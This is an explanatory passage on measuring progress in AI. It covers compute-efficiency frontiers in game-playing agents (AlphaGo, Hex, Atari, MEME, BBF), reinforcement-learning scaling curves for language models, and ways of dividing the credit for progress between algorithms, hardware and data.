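The projection also depends on which points are included. From 1 to 280 GPUs, AlphaGo gained about 400 Elo per tenfold increase. Without the one-GPU result, the gain is only 200, because adding the second GPU raised the rating by 557 points. Projecting a further 150-fold increase from the largest version gives a rating of about 4,050 at the first rate and 3,600 at the second. AlphaGo won the match, but this did not test the projection because DeepMind had improved the program in the meantime.

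### Elo or raw score

Constantin noted that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware produced at most linear growth in Elo. She pointed out that whether this is a poor return depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. The Elo formula gives each player a raw strength of 10^(rating ÷ 400), and the odds in a match are the ratio of the two players' strengths, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in raw strength. She concluded that in games "you get out what you put in", and that deep learning is a way of turning more computing power into better play.

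Taken literally, this means that raw strength is proportional to compute, which requires exactly 400 Elo per tenfold increase. More generally,

raw strength ∝ compute^(Elo gained per tenfold increase ÷ 400).

AlphaGo's results fit proportional returns only if the unusually weak one-GPU version is included. Without it, the exponent is about 0.5, so doubling the hardware multiplies the odds of winning by only about 1.4.

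Constantin extended the argument to Atari, suggesting that the apparently exponential rise in scores Brundage had plotted would plausibly be linear in Elo. But Atari points don't measure the odds of winning, and nothing in the benchmark connects a doubled score with a fixed gain in skill. In some games an agent can double its score just by surviving longer.

She later corrected her reading of image recognition for a similar reason. She had described progress as slowing, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as it nears that limit. Measured by the negative logarithm of the error rate, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly steady, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived. Cutting an error rate from 0.8% to 0.4% adds only 0.4 points of accuracy, but it removes half the mistakes, just as a cut from 20% to 10% does.

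Reading across the graph avoids this problem. Converting Elo to raw strength, or accuracy to log error, keeps systems in the same order, so the compute needed to match a given system stays the same, as does a stepped frontier. The conversion does change slopes, straight lines between points, and whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down.

### A frontier measured by experiment

Most of the uncertainty in these examples comes from combining results that different teams published for other purposes. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured a frontier directly, using Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board with their pieces.

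Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using his own fast version of AlphaZero. He varied the network's depth and width and the length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each pair of agents played 1,024 games. Matches against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, fixed perfect play at 0 Elo, so weaker agents have negative ratings. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours on one model of GPU.

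The best rating at each level of compute formed the frontier. It starts flat, at the level of random play, then rises steadily and flattens again at perfect play. On the rising part, his fitted line is

Elo ≈ 510 × log₁₀(FLOP) − 430 × board size − 4,400.

Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore adds about 500 Elo. Doubling it adds about 150, enough to win 70% of games against the original agent, though Jones gives the figure as roughly two-thirds. Raw strength in Hex scales with training compute to the power of about 1.25, so it grows slightly faster than compute.

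Adding a row and a column to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Frontiers from small boards also predicted those on larger ones, and the error shrank exponentially as Jones included more board sizes. He found no sudden jumps as compute grew, but acknowledged that this might be because Hex has simple rules.

These measurements avoid exchange rates, guessed running times and mixed test conditions. But they cover only one family of methods, so the frontier shows the best results this version of AlphaZero achieved. A different algorithm might reach perfect play with much less compute.

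### Ceilings

Hex shows how a ceiling distorts the upward reading. On a 9×9 board, the fitted line gives −620 Elo at 10¹⁵ FLOP and −110 at 10¹⁶, and it reaches perfect play, which is 0 Elo, at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 510 Elo, but the next adds only 110, because no agent can do better than perfect play.

The same increase in compute would still add about 500 Elo on a larger board, but someone who saw only the last two results might conclude that the method had stopped responding to compute. Similarly, two methods that both play perfectly look equal if you read the graph upwards, even if one needs a hundredth of the compute. Reading across shows the difference, provided that the graph includes the points at which each method first reached perfect play.

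Many Atari games have a maximum score too, such as 21 points in Pong. In Go, nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play, so a flattening curve could mean either that they are close to it or that the method can't improve much further.

### Training compute and playing compute

Similar slopes on the AlphaGo and Hex graphs would mean different things, because AlphaGo's hardware tests varied the compute used to play and the Hex frontier varied the compute used to train. AlphaGo's slope shows how much a finished program improves when it runs on more machines, while the Hex slope shows how much programs improve with longer training.

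Search during play can raise a program's rating a great deal. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves directly from its network, without looking ahead, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move on four TPUs. The same training run could therefore appear at either height on a graph. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, found that doubling the search during play added about 200 Elo even for its final model.

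Jones measured how training compute and playing compute substitute for each other. On the 9×9 Hex board, an agent with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the playing compute. This trade-off ends when the search is down to a single position, because the search can't be reduced any further.

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how much the agent will play. Let T be the original training compute and P the total compute that the original agent would use in play. The options cost

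- original agent: T + P
- agent with more training: 10T + P ÷ 15

The second is cheaper once P exceeds about 9.6T. A researcher who trains an agent for one tournament should usually prefer the first, while a company that runs it for millions of users may prefer the second. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues similarly point out that the more an AI system is used, the closer its average cost per use gets to the cost of running it once.

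A graph of training compute therefore needs to compare programs that use the same amount of computation during play, rather than the same amount of time. In the main Hex results, every agent searched 64 positions per move. The AlphaGo comparison gave every program five seconds per move, but AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs and AlphaGo Zero used four.

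## What games and reinforcement learning show

Most reinforcement-learning papers state how many frames an agent played, but few describe the hardware well enough for readers to work out its compute. The longest record of progress in the field is therefore a record of sample efficiency. Drawing conclusions about compute from it also requires knowing how much calculation each agent did per frame:

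training compute = samples × compute per sample

A method that needs a tenth as many samples as another uses less compute only if it does less than ten times as much calculation per sample.

### Trends in sample efficiency

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) compares how many samples successive algorithms needed to reach the same score. Dorner collected published training curves, found where each first reached the chosen score, and recorded the lowest sample count achieved by the date of each paper. Fitting an exponential curve to these records gives a doubling time for sample efficiency. Papers that set no record still add a point at the existing record, so a period of stagnation lengthens the doubling time.

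The study covered Atari and continuous control, in which an agent moves the joints of a simulated body to make it walk, run or catch a ball. The agent receives the exact positions and speeds of the joints in some control tasks and only images in others.

| Tasks | Combinations of task and score | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, median over 57 games | 4 | 10 to 18 months |
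| Continuous control from joint positions | 10 | 5 to 24 months, average 11 |
| Continuous control from images | 12 | 4 to 9 months, average 5 |

For Atari, the target scores were the median scores of four older agents. Sample efficiency doubled every 11 months at DQN's score, 10 at Double DQN's, 15 at Dueling DQN's and 18 at Categorical DQN's. The choice of target score could matter even more in control tasks. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, sample efficiency doubled every 24 months at a score of 1,000 but every 8 months at a score of 3,000.

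The estimate also depends on the fitting method when records are rare. At Categorical DQN's score, the record changed only once in three years. Dorner's main method gives 18 months, but fitting only the papers that set records gives 1.2 months, and treating time as continuous up to August 2020 gives 43 months. At DQN's score, where the record changed more often, the same three methods give 11, 8 and 12 months, so that estimate is much more reliable.

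Published curves have other weaknesses. Many Atari curves never reached the best score reported in the same paper, and the gap was second largest for DQN. That could make DQN, the starting point, look worse than it was and exaggerate later progress. Progress may also be understated, because Dorner could not obtain a training curve for MuZero, which had a median of 731% after 200 million frames and might have set a new record. The trends also can't continue for long. If the trend for a simulated walker continued, it would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years.

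The number of frames needed to reach a fixed score fell, but the number used in the largest runs rose 450-fold, from 200 million per game for DQN in 2015 to 90 billion for Agent57 in 2020, doubling about every seven months. At the console's normal speed, that is an increase from 38.6 days of play (Dorner mistakenly writes "hours") to 47.6 years. Aitchison and colleagues report more than thousandfold growth, but the ratio of these two run lengths is 450.

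Laboratories could process so many frames because they ran many copies of each game at once. Using tens of TPUs, MuZero processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours, 1,900 times as many per second as DQN.

Dorner also tried to estimate how much the extra frames contributed to scores. The best median score doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, and every 23 months among agents limited to 200 million. Dorner interprets this to mean that about half of the progress came from more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute per sample. The estimate is rough because it relies on a handful of records and assumes that going from 100% to 200% is as much progress as going from 200% to 400%.

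### When fewer samples mean less compute

The DQN variants that dominate Dorner's Atari data all used networks of about the same size, so training them on fewer frames generally took less compute. Rainbow, for example, matched DQN's final score with about a 29th of the frames and at most a 24th of the GPU time.

Researchers later made Rainbow more than ten times as sample-efficient in short runs by changing only its settings, mainly to update its network more often per frame collected. One version used 32 times as much compute per sample. If it needed a tenth as many samples to reach the same score, it used about three times as much compute in total.

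Whether that is a good trade depends on where the samples come from. Simulated frames are cheap. Dorner cites a system that produced a billion frames of a 3D game for $25. A physical robot is slow and can break, so its owner may accept 32 times as much computation to avoid 90% of the trials.

### Human-level scores from two hours of play

The Atari 100k test favors this trade because it limits play to about two hours per game. EfficientZero, a variant of MuZero that plans with a learned model of the game, was the first agent to beat the human reference on both mean and median score. According to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), its median was 116% of the human reference and its mean was 190%. DQN had a median of 96% and a mean of 220% on the same games after 500 times as much play.

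The compute did not fall anything like 500-fold. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, report that EfficientZero trained for about 8.5 hours on four GPUs and 512 CPU cores. At an exchange rate of r, a run took

(8.5 ÷ 24) × (512 + 4r) ≈ 181 + 1.4r core-days.

If one GPU counts as r CPU cores, DQN's run took 8r to 9.5r core-days, so EfficientZero used more compute than DQN if r is below about 22 to 28. It used four to five times as much at r = 5 and a little over half as much at r = 50. The true comparison is probably less favourable to EfficientZero, because its GPUs were several years newer than DQN's and each should count as more cores.

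Schwarzer and colleagues' own agent, BBF (short for "Bigger, Better, Faster"), reached human level on the same test without learning a model of the game. Its interquartile mean was above 100%, about the same as EfficientZero's. They compared the cost of several agents per game:

| Agent | Hardware | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS (learns a model of the game) | Half an A100 | 1 week | 84 |
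| EfficientZero | 4 GPUs and 512 CPU cores | 8.5 hours | 34 |
| SR-SPR (BBF's predecessor) | A quarter of an A100 and 1 CPU | 24 hours | 6 |
| BBF | Half an A100 and 1 CPU | 10 hours | 5 |

Among agents limited to two hours of play, BBF clearly improved compute efficiency. It scored about twice as high as SR-SPR with nearly the same compute, and it needed far less hardware than EfficientZero to reach a similar score.

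The gain over DQN is much less certain. BBF matched DQN's results with a 500th of the play, but it updated its network eight times per step, while DQN updated once every four steps. BBF therefore made 800,000 updates to DQN's 12.5 million, only a 16-fold reduction. BBF also made every layer of its network four times as wide. The arithmetic in most layers grows with the square of the width, so widening alone makes each update take about 16 times as much arithmetic, which cancels the reduction in updates. BBF's total computation was probably similar to DQN's, though other differences between their networks also affect the comparison. BBF took 5 GPU-hours and DQN took 190 or more largely because an A100 is much faster than the GPUs of 2015.

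The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient and more frequent updates as the second. Both increase the computation per sample. Schwarzer and colleagues also reduced computation by removing a component called noisy nets, which had multiplied the operations in each forward pass by 2.5, and found no significant effect on the score. A graph of score against frames would not show that improvement.

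The compute BBF uses depends almost entirely on the number of updates. The full run made 800,000 updates in 5 A100-hours, and a shorter run, with two updates per step for 40,000 steps, made 80,000 at the same rate, in half an A100-hour. A researcher can therefore trade samples for compute by changing the number of updates per step. With two updates per step, BBF matched DQN's final score on 55 games before 200,000 steps, or within 400,000 updates. With eight per step, it did roughly the same in about 100,000 steps and 800,000 updates, using about half as much play and twice as much compute.

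### Agent57's successor

Two hours of play is too little for the hardest Atari games, in which an agent may explore for a long time before it finds any reward. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) instead studied how many frames an agent needs to pass the human reference on all 57 games. Their agent, MEME, needed 390 million frames, 200 times fewer than the 78 billion Agent57 had needed.

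That headline figure compares the slowest game for each agent. Agent57's slowest game was Skiing, where MEME was 721 times as sample-efficient and needed about 108 million frames. Across the 57 games, the mean improvement was 63-fold, the median was 35-fold, and the smallest, on Road Runner, was 9-fold.

The result also applies only to reaching the human reference. MEME's median score after a billion frames was 1,185%, well below Agent57's 1,933% after 90 billion. At 200 million frames, MEME was above human level on 54 games and MuZero on 49, but MuZero had the higher median.

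MEME got more from each frame partly by learning from it more often. Kapturowski and colleagues stored play in overlapping sequences, with each step in two of them, and trained on each sequence six times on average, so the agent learned from each step about 12 times. Earlier versions had become unstable when they learned this intensively, and most of MEME's new components were meant to prevent that. One ignores a training example if learning from it would push the network's estimate too far from a slightly older copy's estimate. MEME also used a deeper network than Agent57, and it trained all of its exploration strategies on every sequence, not only the strategy that had produced it.

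Kapturowski and colleagues compare the agents' frames but not their compute. They do report that MEME used four TPUv4 chips for learning and one for choosing actions, and that it collected about 12,970 frames per second. At that speed,

390 million ÷ 12,970 ≈ 30,000 seconds, or 8.4 hours, which is 42 TPU-hours on five chips.

R2D2, the agent on which DeepMind built Agent57, allows a rough comparison. Dorner lists it at 37.5 billion frames in five days on one GPU and hundreds of CPU cores. At that speed, 78 billion frames would take about 250 GPU-hours, so the 200-fold cut in frames would become a sixfold cut in chip-hours. MEME used about 33 times as much chip time per frame as R2D2. On the median game, that would cancel almost all of the 35-fold cut in frames. On Road Runner, MEME would have used nearly four times as many chip-hours.

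This comparison has errors in both directions. Agent57 must have been slower than R2D2, because it trained separate networks for the game's reward and for exploration, and the comparison leaves out R2D2's CPU cores. Correcting for both would make MEME look better. But a TPUv4 is newer and faster than R2D2's GPU, and correcting for that would make MEME look worse. MEME probably saved compute on the games where Agent57 was slowest, but much less than 200-fold.

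### Go and Dota 2

Direct measurements of compute efficiency in games are rare. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, an OpenAI study mainly about image recognition, include one each for Go and the team video game Dota 2:

| Earlier system | Later system | Reduction in compute at equal skill | Time between them | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
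| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8-fold | About 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

For Go, they started from OpenAI's estimate that AlphaZero's full training run took 4.4 times fewer operations than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero matched the older program after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so the reduction at equal skill was

4.4 × 700,000 ÷ 390,000 ≈ 8.

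The calculation assumes that every training step used the same amount of compute. It also depends on OpenAI's estimates of the two runs' total compute. Hernandez and Brown did not have enough information to include AlphaGo Lee, so the result covers only two closely related programs.

The Dota 2 result comes from a rerun of OpenAI Five's training. The original training took ten months, during which OpenAI's engineers repeatedly changed the network and carried over what it had learned. The game's publisher also released updates about every two weeks, so the agent had to keep adapting to new rules. Two months after the system beat OG, the world champions, OpenAI had trained a new copy from scratch to the same skill level, using the final design and a fixed version of the game.

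Some of the fivefold saving therefore came from not having to develop the system a second time. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that the changing game accounts for part of it, but they could not say how much. A team that reruns a successful project with the final settings will usually use less compute than it did the first time, even without a better algorithm. A fairer test would compare the rerun with another clean run using an older design.

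Hernandez and Brown warn against treating the halving times for either game as long-term trends, because each covers a short period and mostly the work of one laboratory. They add that a further threefold gain in Go and fivefold gain in Dota 2 over five years would be enough to beat the pace they found in image recognition.

They also argue that such comparisons miss the largest gains, because measurement begins only once some system has reached the target score. They suggest that a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed at least a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go at the same level. Nobody has run that experiment, so the gain does not appear in their table.

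### Curves for language models

Laboratories now use reinforcement learning to improve language models, especially at problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely. This stage follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute.

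An Atari emulator produces new frames with little compute, but a language model has to generate its own experience word by word, which takes a lot. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically used 80 GPUs, with 64 generating attempts and only 16 updating the model. They therefore measured progress against GPU-hours instead of samples. They used one type of GPU throughout, Nvidia's GB200, so they didn't have to convert between hardware types.

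Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times. The share of correct attempts is the pass rate. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R as a function of compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
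- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

C_mid and B describe how efficiently a recipe (a complete set of training choices) approaches its ceiling, while A describes how high it can go. Rearranging the formula gives the compute needed for a chosen pass rate:

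C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) ÷ (A − R))^(1 ÷ B)

Khatri and colleagues' results for two batch sizes show why the distinction matters. With 768 attempts per update, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours, B was 1.92 and A was 0.610. With 2,048 attempts, the values were 10,909, 1.70 and 0.645. If both runs started from a pass rate of 30%, a figure chosen here for illustration, the fitted curves give these costs:

| Pass rate to reach | Smaller batch | Larger batch |
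|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,500 GPU-hours | 13,200 GPU-hours |
| 60% | 15,000 GPU-hours | 33,000 GPU-hours |
| 62% | Never | 49,000 GPU-hours |

The smaller batch is almost four times as compute-efficient as the larger one at reaching a pass rate of 50%. It never reaches 62%, so no ratio can be calculated at that level. The curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours, so a laboratory that tested both for only 10,000 GPU-hours would prefer the smaller batch, even though its maximum pass rate is lower.

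Estimates of the compute needed to reach a score near the ceiling are very sensitive to the ceiling's exact value. Khatri and colleagues ran one recipe three times and concluded that differences of less than about 0.02 in the ceiling, A, were not meaningful. If the smaller batch's true ceiling were 0.59 instead of 0.61, that run would never reach 60%. If the ceiling were 0.63, the run would need only about 8,400 GPU-hours to get there. The GPU-hours needed to reach 50% would change much less.

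### What changes the ceiling

Several changes to Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe raised its ceiling, A. The GPUs that generated attempts and those that updated the model used slightly different software, so they computed slightly different probabilities for each word. Doing the model's final calculation with 32-bit numbers reduced this mismatch and raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the rule for turning rewards into updates also raised A by a large margin. Increasing the maximum answer length from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens raised A from 0.610 to 0.645 but increased C_mid more than fourfold.

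Other changes mainly affected efficiency. In the older method of organising the work, the GPUs finish a large batch of attempts before the model learns from any of them. In the newer method, they generate attempts continuously and receive each updated model as soon as it is ready. The ceilings were similar, but the newer method approached its ceiling much faster. Khatri and colleagues credit this partly to less idle time and partly to learning from attempts by more recent versions of the model, two effects that a plot against GPU-hours can't separate.

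A change that raises the ceiling in one recipe may not do so in another. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the versions had ceilings within the 0.02 margin. Even the 32-bit calculation, which had raised the starting recipe's ceiling by 0.09, made little difference to ScaleRL's. The choices still affected efficiency. When all versions were assumed to have the same ceiling, B was 2.01 with the new update rule and 1.77 with the older one. Adding up the ceiling gains from separate tests would therefore exaggerate the total.

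### How far the curves can predict

The curves are meant to help researchers judge a recipe before committing to a full run. In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The predicted ceiling was 0.645, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

The predicted ceiling depended on the formula. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, used almost the same data but predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Leaving out more of the early results lowered the power law's prediction to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645. The two formulas are nearly identical at high compute, so they differ mainly in how they treat the early part of a run.

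This success applies to stable recipes. The recipe based on DeepSeek's published method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more of the model's answers exceeded the length limit and were cut off. A smooth curve fitted to the early part of a run can't predict such a breakdown.

The pass rates also come from problems similar to those used in training. Khatri and colleagues found that pass rates generally rose along with results on outside tests, but when training used small batches, the outside results stalled while the pass rates kept improving. A recipe can therefore be further from its ceiling on one test than on another.

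Each curve also applies only to a fixed model and fixed training data. When Khatri and colleagues applied ScaleRL to a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, the ceiling rose to 0.71, and Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. The comparison leaves out the compute used to pre-train both models, so it doesn't show that Scout is six times as efficient overall.

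Later studies are starting to vary what Khatri and colleagues held fixed. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues trained models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics to see how model size, data and compute interact. *IsoCompute Playbook* divides a fixed compute budget among the number of problems in a batch, the attempts at each problem and the number of updates. The best number of attempts per problem rises with the budget and then levels off. Extra attempts make the model more reliable on easy problems it can already solve and help it solve more of the hard ones. Khatri and colleagues had seen little effect from trading problems for attempts, but they tested only moderate batch sizes and expected that larger ones might show clearer differences.

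## Dividing the credit between algorithms and compute

Effective compute combines better methods and more computing in one number:

E = A × C

Over a given period, C is the growth in physical compute and A is the gain in compute efficiency. If a laboratory's new method needs a quarter of the compute and the laboratory uses 8 times as much compute as before, A is 4, C is 8 and E, their product, is 32. With its old methods, the laboratory would have needed 32 times its original compute to get the same result.

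Gains that multiply are awkward to divide into shares, but their logarithms add up. In this example, algorithms contribute two doublings and compute contributes three, so algorithms get two-fifths of the credit. In general,

algorithmic share = log A ÷ (log A + log C).

The formula assumes that A is the same at every scale and every score, which is doubtful for language models because some improvements help large runs far more than small ones. It also counts every doubling as equally valuable and doesn't treat data as a separate cause. A and C should come from the same task and the same years, but they often don't.

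### ImageNet from 2012 to 2019

The best-known measurement of algorithmic progress comes from Hernandez and Brown, who studied image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet, the 2012 classifier, had the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the test images. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy. By 2019 the number of operations had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

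Fewer passes through the training images and less arithmetic per pass both contributed. These are the networks that set a record for efficiency, compared with AlexNet:

| Network | Total reduction in compute | Reduction in passes | Reduction in FLOP per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 11 | 0.38 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
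| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 22 | 2.0 |

GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet, but it needed far fewer passes, so its total arithmetic was less than a quarter of AlexNet's.

Hernandez and Brown compared the 44-fold gain with an 11-fold gain from cheaper chips. Using those two numbers, the algorithmic share is

log 44 ÷ (log 44 + log 11) = 61%.

The factor of 11 is OpenAI's assumption, based on the traditional form of Moore's law, in which a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years. Seven years at that pace gives 2^3.5, or about 11. OpenAI notes that the real trend had recently slowed. If chips improved more slowly than assumed, algorithms' share of the credit is more than 61%.

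The largest training runs grew much faster than chips improved. OpenAI estimated that their compute rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years before 2012. With that as the denominator, the algorithmic share is

log 44 ÷ (log 44 + log 300,000) = 23%.

The periods in this calculation don't match, since the 44-fold gain runs to 2019. Hernandez and Brown instead used their 2018 figure of 25, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute (25 × 300,000) and an algorithmic share of 20%. The tasks also differ, since the efficiency gain comes from classifying photographs, while the growth in compute is from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low for the largest systems, partly because compute efficiency in machine translation had improved 61-fold in only three years.

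The 61% and the 20% answer different questions. Someone with a fixed budget who wants a classifier as good as AlexNet should use the first, because it compares better methods with cheaper chips. The second concerns what the largest projects could do, and those projects also had much bigger budgets. According to OpenAI, compute grew mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Assuming again that chips doubled in performance every two years, the credit for the increase from 2012 to 2018 divides like this:

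| Cause | Growth | Share of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 25-fold | 20% |
| Better chips | 8-fold | 13% |
| More chips, longer runs and higher spending | 37,500-fold | 67% |

Errors in the compute estimates have little effect on the algorithmic share. If OpenAI's figures for the first and last runs were wrong by a factor of three in opposite directions, the estimated growth in compute would be off by a factor of nine, but the algorithmic share would still be between 18% and 24%.

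The 44-fold gain depends on details of the training. AlexNet had reached almost its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the step size shrank during training, which made many of the newer networks look two to four times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy without much affecting their final accuracy. But the newer networks' designers were not trying to reach AlexNet's accuracy with little compute, so further tuning could only have increased the gain.

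Some improvements come from neither algorithms nor chips. In the DAWNBench competition, the cost of training a classifier to 92.9% accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The number of operations needed to reach that accuracy fell only 10-fold, even over four years. Hernandez and Brown attribute the rest of the cost reduction to cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and programs that kept the hardware busier. An analyst who divides progress only between algorithms and hardware has to count that last kind of engineering as one or the other.

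### Why the order matters

The share formula divides up effective compute. Dividing up the improvement in the score itself is harder, because the value of a new method can depend on how much compute it has. Here is an invented example:

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20 points | 30 points |
| New method | 50 points | 100 points |

The total gain is 80 points. If the researchers adopt the new method first and then buy the new computers, the method adds 30 points, or 37.5% of the gain, and the computers add the other 50. If they buy the computers first, the computers add only 10 points and the method adds 70, or 87.5%.

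The table gives no reason to prefer one order over the other. The method alone adds 30 points and the computers alone add 10. The remaining 40 points appear only when the researchers have both, so whichever is added second gets credit for them.

Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing what several participants earn together, take the average over all possible orders. The method's share is then

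½ × (37.5% + 87.5%) = 62.5%.

Averaging over the two possible orders gives each cause its separate gain plus half of the joint gain, which is 30 + 20 = 50 points for the method and 10 + 20 = 30 for the computers. With three causes, there are six orders to average.

The average is a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict what either change would do alone. A laboratory that already has the new computers should expect the new method to add 70 points, not 50.

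### Shapley values for image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values to divide the credit on ImageNet. They couldn't run every old method on new compute and every new method on old compute. Instead, they fitted a formula to the results of about a hundred published classifiers and used it to estimate the missing combinations. With their estimates filled in and random variation left out, it is

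accuracy = S(compute term) × S(data term)

compute term = 0.889 + 0.159 × years since 2012 + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's)

data term = 1.783 + 0.019 × years since 2012 + 0.063 × ln(images ÷ AlexNet's)

where S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Accuracy here means the share of images for which the top guess is correct. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a shortage of either compute or data holds accuracy down. The number of years stands for algorithms, so anything else that improved steadily over time also counts as algorithmic progress.

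As an example, suppose a classifier from 2018 uses 100 times AlexNet's compute and the same number of images. The formula gives these accuracies:

| | AlexNet's compute | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 methods | 60.7% | 71.2% |
| 2018 methods | 75.1% | 80.7% |

The total gain is 20 percentage points. Algorithms get 14.4 of them (72%) if they are counted first and 9.5 (47%) if they are counted second, so their Shapley share is about 60%. Each cause gets less credit when counted second because accuracy is closer to its ceiling by then, which leaves less to gain. In the invented example, the cause counted second got more credit. Applying the logarithmic formula to the two parts of the compute term gives algorithms 57%, close to the Shapley average.

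Erdil and Besiroglu made the same kind of calculation for pairs of well-known classifiers. These are some of the results:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

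Across all the pairs compared, the share of credit ranged from 24.9% to 70.6% for algorithms and from 29.3% to 49.8% for compute, and was at most 28.1% for data. Algorithms mattered most in the early years, while later classifiers gained more from extra compute and larger image datasets. Epoch AI summarises the overall result as about 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

The formula also implies that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. In the example with 100 times the compute, that uncertainty alone means the algorithmic share under the logarithmic formula could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

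A halving time of nine months is much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16, although 16 is within the nine-month estimate's interval. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the estimate depends on the chosen target accuracy. Their own formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 at 80% and only 0.7 at 88%. As the target approaches the highest accuracy the old methods can reach, the compute those methods would need grows without limit, so almost any newer method looks enormously more efficient.

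Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that Hernandez and Brown underestimated progress by running the older networks with modern software libraries. This explanation is less convincing, because both studies mainly counted operations, and a faster library does the same operations in less time. The choice of classifiers may matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu left out networks that a computer search had helped to design, including EfficientNet, the last record in Hernandez and Brown's series.

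### Old and new SAT solvers

Researchers can fill in all four cells of the table by running old and new programs on both old and new machines. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* with satisfiability (SAT) solvers, programs that check whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

They took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. The old machine had a 1999 Pentium III processor, and the new one was a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. Counting a problem as solved if any of the three solvers in a group solved it, the results were:

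| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers alone added 37 problems, and so did the new machine alone. Together they added 111, so a third of the gain appeared only in combination. Algorithms get 33% of the credit if they are counted first and 67% if they are counted second, so their Shapley average is 50%. Because each change alone added the same number of problems, that average would be 50% whatever the new solvers had scored on the new machine. This is useful because their score there, 198, is almost the maximum, and a harder set of problems might have shown a larger joint gain.

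The average solver in each group gives a slightly different answer:

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average old solver | 53 | 80 |
| Average new solver | 94 | 191 |

Algorithms get 30% or 80% of the credit, depending on whether we count algorithms or hardware first, and 55% on average. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

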